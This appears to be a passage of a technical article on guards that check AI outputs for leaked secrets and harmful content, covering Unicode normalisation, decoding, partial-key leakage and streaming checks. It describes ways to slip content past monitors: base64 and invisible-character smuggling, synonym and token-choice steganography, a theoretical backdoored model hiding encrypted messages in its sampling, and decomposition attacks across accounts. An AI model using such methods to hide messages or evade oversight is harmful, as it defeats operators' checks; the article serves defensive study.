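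The same judge removed replies and scored the rest, so some of that improvement was inevitable. ROUGE-L is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the judge. It fell from 80% to 2% for the simplest attacks and from 58% to 17% for the hardest. The guard clearly helped, but some of the file's wording still got through.

Giving a judge the protected text creates another place where the text can leak. With exact data matching, the software holds only hashes of the customer table, but a judge needs readable text. If another company runs the judge, that company also receives the text. The judge's explanations may quote the text, so the operator has to protect the logs as well.

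Showing the judge the source text also takes more computation. If a system prompt has 3,000 tokens and a reply has 200, a judge that sees both reads 16 times as much for every reply as one that sees only the reply, although reusing the computation for the unchanged prompt can reduce the extra work. This is manageable for one system prompt or a few important memos. An archive of 100,000 documents won't fit in the judge's input, so other software has to select the relevant ones first. If it selects them by word overlap or with a weak embedding model, the judge may never see the document that a translated reply came from.

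*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a guard that reads only the user's messages and has no access to the secret system prompt. It looks for direct requests for the prompt and for series of related questions that seem designed to extract it. Across several mixtures of attacks and ordinary messages, it caught at least 91% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless messages.

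AdvGuard can't detect whether the system prompt has leaked, because it has no access to that prompt or to the model's replies. When Nayan and colleagues tested it against attackers who adapted to the model's replies, exact matches with the system prompt fell to 0–1% and substring matches to 1–9%, but neither measure would detect a paraphrase.

When a guard finds a leak and refuses to answer, the refusal can itself reveal information. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an email assistant whose hidden instructions limit it to 100 words. A user can ask the assistant to repeat different guesses at the limit. If the guard blocks only guesses close to 100, the user can work out the limit from which guesses are refused. Their dummy prompt prevents this because the assistant repeats every guess, right or wrong. Any guard that visibly blocks matches to a secret can have the same problem, including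 one that checks only for exact matches.

### Altered copies of images

Images need a different kind of fingerprint. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel does, so saving a picture at a different quality prevents a match. A perceptual hash records rough features, such as which areas are lighter than their neighbours, and software treats two images as copies if their hashes differ in only a few bits. This usually works after resizing or recompression, though heavy cropping or rotation can defeat it. Allowing more bits to differ catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. Newly generated images aren't on any list of known images, so a filter for an image generator also needs a classifier that detects harmful content in the picture itself.

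## Can a guard catch harmful content that has been encoded?

Checks for copied or paraphrased text work only if the guard can read the output. If a model writes the sentence about the Leeds plant in Morse code, the output shares no words with the memo, but anyone who knows Morse can read it.

A guard's options depend on who knows how to undo the change to the text. Some changes are accidental, such as a line break in the middle of a card number. Standard encodings such as Morse code follow published rules, so software can reverse them once it recognises them. A private code is much harder to handle because only the sender and the recipient know the rule.

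### Putting text into one standard form

Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to every character in the world's main writing systems. The same visible text can have several different sets of numbers. "Ç" can be a single character or a C followed by a separate cedilla, and the Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a". A thorough guard removes these differences in steps:

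1. Convert the output to a Unicode normal form.
2. Remove invisible characters.
3. Replace look-alike characters with a standard one.
4. Decode any standard encodings, up to a fixed depth, and repeat the first three steps on the result.
5. Check both the original output and the normalised versions.

For the first step, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four normal forms. NFC and NFD merge only sequences that represent the same character and should look identical. For "Ç", NFC joins the letter and its accent, and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD also merge characters that look different but are closely related, such as wide and ordinary digits, so they help a guard find a card number written in wide digits. But they also turn 10⁵ into 105, which is a different number. The consortium warns that these two forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".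 A guard can avoid the problem by normalising a copy for its checks and sending the user the original.

Invisible characters can split a forbidden word without changing how it looks, and they can also encode text themselves. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes a block of 128 invisible "tag" characters that were designed to mark a text's language but that attackers can use to hide instructions to a model.

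Some languages need invisible characters, however. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), one such character distinguishes the Persian for "a letter" from the Persian for "names of". The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka also contain invisible characters. This is another reason to remove these characters only from the guard's copy.

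Normal forms don't merge the Cyrillic "а" with the Latin "a", because they are different letters. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table that maps such characters to standard look-alikes. To compare two strings, software converts each to the normal form NFD, deletes the invisible characters, applies the table and converts the result to NFD again. Strings with the same resulting "skeleton" look alike. If the text includes a right-to-left script such as Hebrew, the software first puts the characters in their on-screen order.

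Skeletons are only useful for comparison with other skeletons. The table turns the digit 1 into a lower-case L, so the test card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 would lose most of its digits and no longer match a card number pattern. The guard should search for numbers before this step and use skeletons only to look for listed strings, such as passwords or code names. If it stores the skeletons of those strings, it has to recompute them whenever it switches to a new version of Unicode.

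The order of the steps can also matter. The look-alike table has about 6,565 entries and disagrees with NFKC on 31 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The table matches characters by appearance, so it turns the long s in old books (ſ) into an f, while NFKC goes by what the character represents and turns it into an ordinary s.

Normalisation can help learned judges as well as pattern checks. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a classifier that detects AI-written text. Normalising the texts it had to classify effectively defended against look-alike and invisible characters, but normalising its training data was a mistake because this removed the altered examples it could have learned from. A judge of harmful outputs would probably also benefit from normalising the outputs it checks but not its training data.

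The software that displays the output must not change the text after the guard has checked it. If that software silently deletes a damaged character, the text on either side joins up and can form a forbidden word that wasn't there when the guard checked. Sivonen (2018), in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, argued that deleting damaged characters is more dangerous than reporting an error or putting a visible marker in their place. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* also offers advice on such matters, but the consortium stopped maintaining it in 2014 and warns that parts of it may be misleading.

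### Decoding, and when to stop

In base64, "Leeds" becomes "TGVlZHM=". Cleaning up the characters won't reveal the original word, so the guard has to decode it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested a scanner that checks the inputs of AI agents that make payments. The scanner caught look-alike and invisible characters and several other disguises, but missed base64 and URL encoding (the percent signs and codes in web addresses) because it had no step for decoding them.

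A guard can't simply decode everything that could be base64, because some ordinary words are also valid base64. The word "password", for example, decodes to six bytes of nonsense. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), which looks for personal data in web traffic, decodes a string only if it fits a strict pattern and the result is mostly printable text. Checking for printable text works much better on long strings. A random byte has a 95 in 256 chance of being a printable English character or symbol, so a random eight-character base64 string decodes to entirely printable text about once in 380 tries, and a 16-character string about once in 150,000.

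The same system keeps the original text alongside the decoded version, because decoding can damage text that wasn't encoded. For instance, URL decoding can turn a plus sign into a space, so "ava+work@example.com" becomes "ava work@example.com", and an email pattern would then find the wrong address. The system also records where each decoded passage came from, because a guard needs that information for masking.

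A guard needs to limit how many layers it decodes, because one encoding can contain another. A guard with four decoders that tries every sequence up to three layers deep could produce 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 decoded versions of a single output. Most attempts would fail quickly on ordinary text, but each successful one produces a version that takes time to check and could cause a false match. The guard also needs to limit the size of the decoded data, because a small compressed file can expand until it fills the computer's memory.

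No decoding depth is enough for every case, because someone can always add another layer of encoding. If the text still seems to be encoded when the guard reaches its limit, blocking or escalating the output makes more sense than letting it through.

A guard has a further reason to stop decoding when the content is a computer command. Some commands build other commands as they run, so the only sure way to find out what they will do is to run them. Yang ruled this out because it would carry the risk that the guard is meant to prevent. AgentTrust instead applies nine fixed rewrites to the text of a command, such as replacing a variable with its value, and never executes anything. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a similar system that refers commands disguised in unfamiliar ways to a person. The system looks for features such as one command nested inside another, which are also common in legitimate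 scripts, so the person might have a lot to review.

### How normalisation creates false alarms

Normalisation can make harmless text look harmful. For example, if a guard removes the spaces between the column headings 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, it gets the 16-digit number 2023202420252026, which passes the Luhn check for card numbers. A rule that relies on that check alone would flag this as a card number. Also checking the opening digits against the ranges that card companies use would prevent the error.

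Removing accents can turn one word into another. The classifier in *DeBERTa-ConPara* removes them, which may be fine for detecting AI-written text, but in Spanish this turns "año" (year) into "ano" (anus). A profanity filter that did the same would flag harmless text such as New Year greetings.

Having a look-alike in another script is also weak evidence that a string is a disguise. Someone can imitate the word "scope" entirely in Cyrillic letters, but that doesn't make the English word suspicious. The Unicode Consortium warns that testing whether a string has such a look-alike will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

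How much normalisation is safe depends on what the guard is looking for. Heavy normalisation does little harm when searching for a random password, because accidental matches stay extremely rare. Searches for card numbers and birth dates already produce many accidental matches, and joining separate pieces of text creates more. For these, the guard should remove only the separators that people normally put in them, and require more evidence if a match appears only after normalisation.

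### Searching for a secret or for its shape

In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) compared checks that know the secret with checks that don't. As part of a larger study of leak audits, they trained language models on invented 16-character access codes and collected 26,854 outputs from the models. They counted an output as a leak if it contained the full code after they removed everything except letters and digits, or after they also decoded base64 once.

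Three of the six judges had the secret. One searched for the exact string, one searched after normalisation, and one used the study's own definition of a leak, so it was right by definition. An exact search misses the secret if there are spaces between its characters, and a search without decoding misses it in base64.

The other three judges had to decide without the secret, and their designs make some errors predictable:

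| Judge without the secret | What it counted as a leak | A predictable error |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | A word such as "code" or "password", plus a long run of letters or digits | Flags "I can't share the confidential code", because "confidential" is long enough |
| Llama Guard 3 | Any "unsafe" verdict | An access code may be harmless by its general safety policy |
| Qwen3-32B | A "yes" when asked whether the reply reveals or encodes the code | Misses a code after the first 1,000 characters, which is all it read |

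Even a guard that read every output perfectly would have trouble identifying a leak without knowing the secret, because a model can invent a code in the right format. In a separate test, Feng and Stiller measured how often this happens, using a detector that ignores the code's value and looks only for 16 characters in a row from a set of 32 capital letters and digits. The detector used the same clean-up and decoding as the definition of a leak, so it couldn't miss one, and its 100% recall is a result of its design rather than a finding.

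The detector flagged 11,400 outputs, of which 6,426 contained the real code, a precision of 56.37%. Precision ranged from 45.05% to 82.00% across the ten model configurations. The detector also flagged about 24% of the outputs that didn't contain the code. Some of these false alarms could come from the clean-up, which removes spaces and so turns "ALL STAFF MUST LEAVE", for example, into a run of 17 permitted letters.

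Leaks would be much rarer in ordinary use than in this collection, where 24% of outputs leaked, so precision could be far lower. But a normal chatbot probably invents fewer access codes than models trained on them, which would mean fewer false alarms. A guard that has the secret, or a hash of it, can remove nearly all these false alarms by comparing values.

Even a guard that has the secret can detect it only in forms its software can reverse. A secret encoded twice in base64 would not have counted as a leak in this study. The formal part of the paper also excludes any leak that no efficient decoder could recognise.

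### If any sentence could be a code

Glukhov and colleagues prove that private codes make it impossible to judge outputs by meaning in a fully consistent way. Their theorem concerns all outputs up to some length *n*, of which the provider permits a set *P*. It makes two main assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation *g* that the user asks for.
- If an output *x* is forbidden, then *g*(*x*) is forbidden too, provided the user knows how to reverse *g*.

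If the guard doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse, the theorem says that *P* must contain either every output or none.

If a provider has to forbid every output that a user could decode into a forbidden one, then forbidding one output means forbidding them all. Suppose the provider forbids "We are closing the Leeds plant in May" and permits "The café opens at nine". A user who knows a code that swaps these two sentences and leaves all others unchanged will read the café sentence as news of the closure, so the provider has to forbid it too. A similar code exists for every other permitted sentence.

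The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion assumes that the user knows any code they *might* know. Hardly anyone who asks about a café's opening hours has such a code. A provider that accepts a small risk can permit the answer, so a filter can still be useful even though the theorem rules out a guarantee.

The swap also carries very little information. Both sides must already have the sentence about Leeds to agree on the swap, so the café sentence only confirms that the Leeds sentence is true. That could be a serious leak if the closure is secret, but nobody can learn how to make a weapon this way, because the instructions would already have to be in the codebook.

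A user who wants to receive something new needs a general method, such as encryption, that works on any text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would have to rely on such methods. They also point out that language models make mistakes when transforming text, although a model that can run code doesn't have that problem. Encrypted text normally looks like a random string, so a guard that can't read it may still be able to detect that something is wrong.

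Another assumption is that the guard judges the output alone. A user often has to explain the code to the model, and a guard with access to the conversation can read the explanation. It could then decode the output or refuse the request. This doesn't help if the model learned the code elsewhere, for example because somebody tampered with its training.

The paper answers that the request could contain a program, and by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can work out what every program will do. But it concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A guard also doesn't have to understand every program, because it can refuse to let the model process its answers with a program the guard can't follow.

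A list of pre-approved replies limits private codes but doesn't completely prevent them, since the choice of reply can carry a message. With 1,000 approved replies, each choice carries at most about ten bits (log₂ 1,000), roughly enough for two letters.

### Codes that look like ordinary writing

A general code can hide a message in the choice between words that would fit equally well, such as "big" and "large", so it doesn't have to look random. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested defences against two codes of this type and one that used invisible characters. They hid messages in answers from two small open models. All three codes worked on 104 of the answers, so they could compare the defences on the same texts.

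Removing invisible characters destroyed every message hidden in them but left the word-choice messages intact. Those required a second model to rewrite the answer in different words. Rewriting every answer worked almost perfectly, but rewriting only the answers that a detector had flagged worked much less well:

| | Every answer rewritten | Sensitive detector | Detector with few false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
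| Messages in token choices destroyed | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 51 of 104 |
| Messages in synonyms destroyed | 103 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| Harmless answers rewritten | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The synonym code was hard to detect partly because it changed so little. Each answer carried only one to four bits. The code based on token choices carried about one bit per token, so a 256-token answer could hold a password of about 32 characters. Sending the same password with the synonym code would take at least 64 answers. These results are therefore somewhat reassuring for an operator worried about bulk leaks, but not for one worried about leaking a single yes or no.

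The token code also required access to the model's probabilities, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have, so it would suit somebody who had tampered with the system. Rewriting every answer is a lot to do to guard against such a person, because each rewrite takes time and could introduce mistakes. Dimgba and Williams measured the effect on quality only with other models' scores, not with human readers.

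Better codes could make detection impossible. The paper cites earlier work on codes that leave the probability of every possible text unchanged, so a detector that reads only the text can't distinguish text with a hidden message from text without one. Rewriting the text might still destroy the message.

### A proof that some models could hide harm from any filter

Ball and colleagues let the guard read the user's request as well as the answer, which Glukhov and colleagues do not. Even so, if time-lock puzzles (the slow-to-solve puzzles mentioned earlier) exist, any model *M* can have a malicious counterpart *M*′ that no efficient guard can distinguish from *M*.

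A language model normally uses random numbers to choose between likely tokens. *M*′ replaces some of those numbers with an encrypted message and a puzzle whose solution is the key. Both look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so *M*′ writes the same sort of text as *M*. Someone who knows how the model chooses its tokens can work back from the text to the numbers, but must then solve the puzzle to read the message.

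The puzzle is to calculate *r*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> modulo *n*, the remainder after dividing by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. As far as anyone knows, a person without the primes has to start with *r* and square repeatedly, *t* times in a row, and extra computers don't help. The person who set the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

In a toy version with *r* = 2, *n* = 55 and *t* = 10, squaring 2 ten times modulo 55 gives 16. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can divide the exponent 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, by 4 × 10 and use the remainder, 24, as the exponent instead. Calculating 2<sup>24</sup> modulo 55 also gives 16 and takes only five multiplications. When *t* is large, this shortcut avoids far more multiplications.

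The proof defeats every efficient guard by making the puzzle so long that no realistic recipient could solve it either. The harm comes from a "harmfulness oracle", a stand-in for the way the world responds to an output. The oracle isn't a computer program, so it doesn't need time to solve the puzzle. The result is therefore quite different from a case where a criminal receives hidden instructions and follows them. A recipient with a secret key would be more realistic, and Ball and colleagues prove such results for harmful requests that pass an input filter.

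The theorem proves only that such models can exist. Someone would have to build one, or alter an ordinary chatbot to hide messages in its random choices. The paper calls the models in its main result, on input filters, "contrived and deliberately pathological", but argues that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a fair reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, particularly if the model comes from someone the operator doesn't trust.

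### Refusing what the guard can't read

Many applications, such as a shop's chatbot, never need to answer in base64 or Morse code, so a guard can block encoded answers without decoding them. *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS News, 2025) describes a "zero-tolerance" option that does this with a feature for banning whole topics.

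Checking whether text is readable is much easier than working out whether it has a hidden meaning. The guard can measure what share of an answer is known words, or look for long strings that seem random. It still needs exceptions for order numbers, web addresses and similar strings. The operator should also test it on every language that customers use, because a guard with an English word list would reject an answer in Welsh.

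A coding assistant can't follow such a strict rule, since programs legitimately contain encoded images, file hashes and security certificates. Its guard could allow encoded text only where the task calls for it, and decode what it can before letting that text through. If a user asks for help with a web page, an encoded string that decodes to a small picture is probably fine. But an encoded string in an answer about the company's holiday policy would be a good reason to stop the output, whatever the string decoded to.

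## How much has leaked when only part of a secret appears?

An exact match can miss a leak even when the guard can read every character of the output, because the model may have written only part of the secret. A reply containing half of an access key passes the check, but somebody may be able to work out the rest. A better measure of partial leakage is the number of guesses that person would still need.

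### Counting the guesses that remain

Suppose a key has 16 characters, each chosen at random from 32 symbols. There are 32<sup>16</sup>, or 2<sup>80</sup>, possible keys, so somebody who knows nothing about the key faces 80 bits of uncertainty. If a reply reveals *k* of the *n* characters in a random key, and each character could be any of *A* symbols, the number of bits that remain is

(*n* − *k*) log₂ *A*

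Revealing eight of the 16 characters leaves 40 bits unknown, or about 1.1 trillion possible keys. A computer that tests a billion keys a second could try them all in 18 minutes. Without the fragment, it would need about 38 million years.

A billion guesses a second is modest for an attacker who can test them offline, for example against a stolen hash of the key. In one script, the programmer atoponce assumes that a single gaming graphics card can make 164 billion guesses a second against MD5, a fast and outdated hash function. At that speed, the search would take about seven seconds.

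In 2020, the investor Alistair Milne offered one bitcoin to anyone who could work out the key to a digital wallet, and published its 12-word recovery phrase one word at a time, according to the International Business Times. The phrase contained 128 bits of randomness and each word revealed 11, so 40 bits remained after eight words. The software developer John Cantrell told the podcaster Stephan Livera that Milne had planned to release the last four words together, thinking nobody could guess that many in time. Cantrell checked over a trillion phrases in 30 hours on a cluster of graphics processors and won the bitcoin. The search took hours instead of minutes largely because the wallet standard repeats its hash function 2,048 times for every guess.

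The same 40 bits may be enough protection if the attacker can only test guesses by logging in. On a website that allows ten attempts an hour, trying every remaining key would take about 12.5 million years. But a limit on attempts does little to protect a short secret. If a chatbot reveals two digits of a four-digit PIN, 100 possibilities remain, and an attacker making ten attempts an hour can try them all in ten hours.

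### When the missing part is predictable

The formula overstates the remaining uncertainty if the hidden characters aren't random. For example, five hidden digits have 100,000 possible values, but the first five digits of a US social security number can sometimes be predicted. In *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, Acquisti and Gross (2009) found that the numbers were correlated with date and place of birth, and used public death records to learn the pattern. They predicted the first five digits in a single attempt for 44% of people born after 1988 and 7% of those born between 1973 and 1988, according to eWeek's *Identity Theft*. If a chatbot reveals the last four digits for somebody in that 44%, anyone who can make the same prediction has the whole number.

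Acquisti and Gross (2009) suggested that laws hiding only the first five digits of a Social Security number may be misguided. Their method of predicting those digits wouldn't work on the random numbers issued since 2011, but many adults still have older ones.

A fragment can also identify a person without revealing the rest of the number. In *May I have the last four digits of your social?*, Cook recalls professors posting students' grades under the last four digits of their social security numbers. Four digits have 10,000 possible values, so in a company of 500 people, about 95% of employees would have last four digits that no colleague shares. Anyone with the staff list could match a leaked fragment to a name.

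Public facts can narrow the search in the same way. *New threats to health data privacy* describes a simulated attack in which a patient's gender, birthday and location were enough to find her name and address in public records. General detectors offer little protection against this, since Presidio found only 2% of the partial mentions in the REDACT test.

### How long a fragment should trigger the guard?

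A guard that has the secret can check whether any run of *w* characters in the output also appears in the secret. This works like n-gram matching of long documents, with the same trade-off, but on characters instead of words. If the output contains *L* random characters from the same 32 symbols, the expected number of accidental matches is about

(*L* − *w* + 1)(*n* − *w* + 1) / 32<sup>*w*</sup>

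For the 16-character key and a file with 10,000 random characters, the formula gives these results:

| Window | Longest fragment that passes | Uncertainty left | Expected accidental matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 characters | 1 character | 75 bits | 146 |
| 4 characters | 3 characters | 65 bits | 0.12 |
| 6 characters | 5 characters | 55 bits | 0.0001 |
| 8 characters | 7 characters | 45 bits | 0.00000008 |
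| 16 characters (exact match) | 15 characters | 5 bits | Practically none |

A filter that looks only for the whole key can let through 15 of its 16 characters, which leaves an attacker only 32 guesses. Flagging any six consecutive characters of the key catches much shorter fragments and still causes hardly any false alarms. A company with 1,000 keys would get 1,000 times as many accidental matches as a company with one, or about one for every ten files.

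The operator can choose a window by deciding how much uncertainty about the key must remain. Suppose an attacker should have at most a one in a million chance of finding the key within a year. With ten login attempts an hour, the attacker can make about 88,000 guesses a year, so at least 88 billion keys must remain possible, or about 36 bits of uncertainty. A reply could reveal eight characters and still meet this standard.

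Against an offline attacker who makes a billion guesses a second, about 75 bits of the key must stay secret, so a reply can reveal only one character. Enforcing that limit takes a two-character window, which would match constantly, so the operator would do better to issue a longer key. A 32-character key has 160 bits, and an eight-character window would keep at least 125 of them secret after a single fragment leaks.

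A reply can also contain several fragments. Two separate runs of five characters would pass a six-character window, but together they leave only 30 bits unknown, which take about one second to guess offline. A guard can catch this by recording every four-character match and blocking the output once the matches cover, say, eight of the key's characters. Accidental matches would rarely reach that total in one file.

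These calculations assume the key is random, not an ordinary word like the password "Liverpool". A customer of CircleCI, whose software builds and tests programs automatically, complained that the software was blanking out the word "heap" throughout the logs. It masks every value customers store as a secret, so presumably somebody had stored that word. Microsoft's *Set secret variables* describes the opposite policy for a similar product. If the secret is "abc123", the product never masks "abc" on its own, because masking fragments would make logs unreadable. Both companies' choices make sense for logs full of ordinary words, but Microsoft's rule would let through half of a random key.

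### Fragments split between chunks or replies

Many chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, so the guard has to check the text in chunks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) shows a greeting arriving as "Hel", "lo, " and so on when the interval is three characters. A check that read each chunk separately would miss the word "Hello". The default interval of 50 characters makes such splits rarer but doesn't prevent them.

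The usual solution is to check each chunk together with the end of the previous one. With the default settings in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, each check covers 200 new tokens and the last 50 from the previous chunk. But the user receives each chunk before the check runs, unless the operator chooses the slower setting. AWS offers a similar choice. In its faster mode, according to *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, inappropriate text can reach the user before the scan finishes, and the guard can't mask sensitive information.

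Even the slower setting can leak part of a key. Suppose one chunk ends with the first eight characters of the 16-character key, and the next chunk begins with the other eight. The guard finds no exact match in the first chunk, so it releases it. It then reads across the boundary, finds the whole key, and blocks the second chunk, but the user already has half the key.

To prevent this, the guard must hold back the end of each chunk until it has checked the start of the next. For an exact match on a 16-character key, holding back 15 characters is enough. If the guard also looks for the key with a single space between characters, the key takes up 31 characters and the guard must hold back 30, a delay readers would barely notice.

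Buffering doesn't help when the model spreads a secret over several replies. If three replies each reveal a different five-character fragment, a check for six-character matches misses all three, yet only five bits of the secret remain unknown. The guard must therefore record which parts of the secret each user has received. It can store positions, such as "characters 1 to 5", to avoid keeping another copy of the key.

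Accidental matches also build up in such a record. With a four-character window, a user who receives 100 files like the one in the table would get about 12 accidental matches. These could cover most of the key, and the guard would falsely report a leak. Using a longer window for the permanent record avoids this, but it also misses the shortest genuine fragments.

Small leaks can add up to a substantial one. *It Takes Two* (2026) measured the share of a user's private attributes that a small model had inappropriately disclosed at least once over a series of tasks. The share reached about 26% after 48 tasks. If the risk were constant, it would be only about 0.6% per task, so testing one task at a time could make the model look quite safe. Additional training kept the share below 5%.

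### Hints that contain none of the secret

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit on average. Forty answers that each halve the possibilities reveal as much about the example key as eight of its characters. Learning a password's length also reveals log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if every length from 8 to 16 characters is equally likely.

A single answer can sometimes reveal the entire secret, such as a "yes" when someone asks whether the Leeds plant is closing. An unexpected answer also carries more information than an expected one. If 2% of employees have an illness, confirming that a particular person has it reveals log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information.

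Masking a secret can reveal it, just as a refusal can. Atlassian's bug report *Secured variables indirectly leak in logs* describes software that replaced a secret wherever it appeared. If a company used its own name as the secret, the software would mask the name in a web address that readers already knew, so they could work out the secret.

Language models can hint at a secret even when told not to. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared. A model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to match one of the secret words to its story. It was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For two equally likely options, this accuracy corresponds to about a quarter of a bit of information. Some hints were obvious, such as a description of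 a stringed instrument when the word was "violin", so a judge that knew the secret could catch them.

Telling models to avoid anything associated with the secret word often made them write about something conspicuously different. For GPT-5.4, the reader then chose the right story of the two only 8.8% of the time, so picking whichever story the reader rejected would have been right 91% of the time. Short jokes leaked nothing, largely because several models told the same stock jokes whatever the secret was.

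Numbers can leak even more completely. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, told eight commercial models to protect a secret number while answering unrelated requests. All eight refused to reveal it directly. The researchers then trained a decoder for each model to recognise how the number affected its ordinary answers. The decoders recovered every two-digit number tested from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers from Opus. For Gemini, uncertainty about a two-digit number fell from 6.64 bits to 0.54.

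The protected number seems to leak mainly because models avoid writing it, so it can be inferred from its absence. With Opus, telling the model more emphatically to protect the number made it easier to recover. A guard that searches for the secret can't detect this, because each answer is harmless and only the pattern across many answers reveals the number.

The attack works only if the attacker can query the same model to train the decoder and knows the secret's length. Requests for numbers leaked the most, while open-ended writing leaked almost nothing about numeric secrets. Two of the models never leaked more than chance for secrets of four or more digits.

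The effect was also weaker for personal facts. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a particular fact about a user was in Opus's context. It detected 14.0% of the facts that were present, compared with 8.2% for a language model that checked for explicit mentions, at the same false-positive rate of 2.4%. That test covered only one user profile.

### When acceptable answers add up to a harmful one

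Separate facts can together reveal something private that none of them reveals alone. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an assistant the date of an appointment and later mentions its booking code. In another session, the assistant reads a public directory that shows the code stands for a counselling programme. If the user then asks for a packing list, the assistant may mention the counselling, although the list doesn't require it.

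The study tested 288 invented cases of this type with six memory systems and a small language model. Depending on the memory system, the model stated the full private connection in at least two of three attempts for 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. That share was 22.9% when the model could read the whole history. Removing the clues that linked the records could change whether the model disclosed the connection, even when every individual detail remained.

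Checking each record when the assistant saves it therefore isn't enough, because the records don't yet reveal anything private. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that assessing privacy harm requires considering what a system later infers and where the information goes. A guard on the final answer is more likely to catch these leaks, because the answer states the private connection.

With dangerous knowledge, there may be no such final answer, because a person can combine the pieces without the model's help, as somebody could with the parts of a ransomware program. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the danger by how much the answers increase somebody's confidence in a harmful conclusion. If its probability in that person's mind rises from *p* to *p*′, the leakage is

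*p*′ log (*p*′ / *p*)

With base-2 logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 in the probability a person assigns to a conclusion counts as 2.85 bits. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but counts as only 0.03 bits, because the person still thinks the conclusion is very unlikely.

To test the idea, the researchers let a small model consult a larger one about multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry. Llama Guard 3 checked both the requests and the replies. Exchanges that were each harmless on their own generally leaked more than a standard jailbreak and triggered fewer flags. In biology, with Mistral 7B as the small model, average leakage was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak, and the filter raised an average of 0.34 flags per attempt, compared with 1.15. Choosing between listed answers is much easier than carrying out a dangerous plan, so these results don't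 measure how much practical help a criminal would get.

### Limiting the total, and what it costs

Glukhov and colleagues propose a limit, ε, on expected leakage. They average leakage over all the replies the model might give, counting only increases in the attacker's confidence in harmful conclusions. A guard meets the limit for *k* exchanges if no choice of *k* questions raises expected leakage above ε for any attacker whose initial beliefs fall within a specified range.

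If each reply leaks at most ε bits, *k* replies leak at most *k*ε bits plus an amount that depends on how the replies are related. The extra amount is there because one reply may be useless without another. It is zero if the replies are independent given what the attacker already believes, and an operator who wants to limit 100 such replies to one bit in total can allow each reply 0.01 bits.

The paper describes a guard that could enforce this. It returns the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. To find *t*, the operator divides ε by the largest expected leakage from any single question, capping the result at 1. If the worst question would leak two bits and the limit ε is 0.01, *t* is 0.005, so users get an answer once in 200 attempts on average. Asking again doesn't defeat the limit because every attempt counts towards the 100.

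The guard becomes less useful in the same proportion, for honest users as well as malicious ones. A second theorem shows that no design can fully avoid this conflict. Under any guard that meets the limit, people can still learn a lot if their questions have little to do with the harmful one, or if the answer would make an attacker more confident in something harmless, but a toxicologist who needs the same facts as a poisoner would learn very little.

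No operator could calculate this limit for an ordinary chatbot, because doing so would require a list of harmful questions, a description of what attackers already believe and the leakage from every question they might ask. Because the limit applies to an average, it also permits a rare reply that reveals everything. The theory is more useful for showing what a guarantee would involve than for designing a working filter.

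A practical monitor can instead look for suspicious patterns across conversations. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built one that groups similar conversations from different accounts, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. When a group accumulates enough weak signs of misuse, a language model reviews the conversations together. In simulated traffic, this caught cyberattacks spread over several accounts 30% earlier than checking conversations separately, and it added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

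*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that a monitor tracking how much of a secret has leaked needs access to the history of everyone who shares the answers. Similar questions from several accounts could come from one group or from strangers with the same interest, and the text may not show which.

### Protecting the secret without inspecting the text

A model can't leak a key that it never receives. For instance, an agent can ask a separate payment program, which keeps the key, to send money. Microsoft recommends a version of this called managed identities, which let software connect to cloud services without explicit credentials. The payment program must also keep the key out of its error messages, since the model will read those.

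AWS suggests removing sensitive data from documents before adding them to the database that a chatbot searches, but any data the removal software misses, such as a name, will still reach the model.

If the model needs to refer to a person but not by their real name, the application can replace the name with a tag. AWS offers a feature that does this in prompts, using tags such as "NAME-1". An application that keeps its own list of tags and names can restore the real name after the model has written, for example, a letter. Some tasks require more information than a tag provides, but often not the whole value. To decide whether a customer may buy alcohol, the model needs to know only whether the person is old enough, so the application can supply that fact and withhold the birth date.

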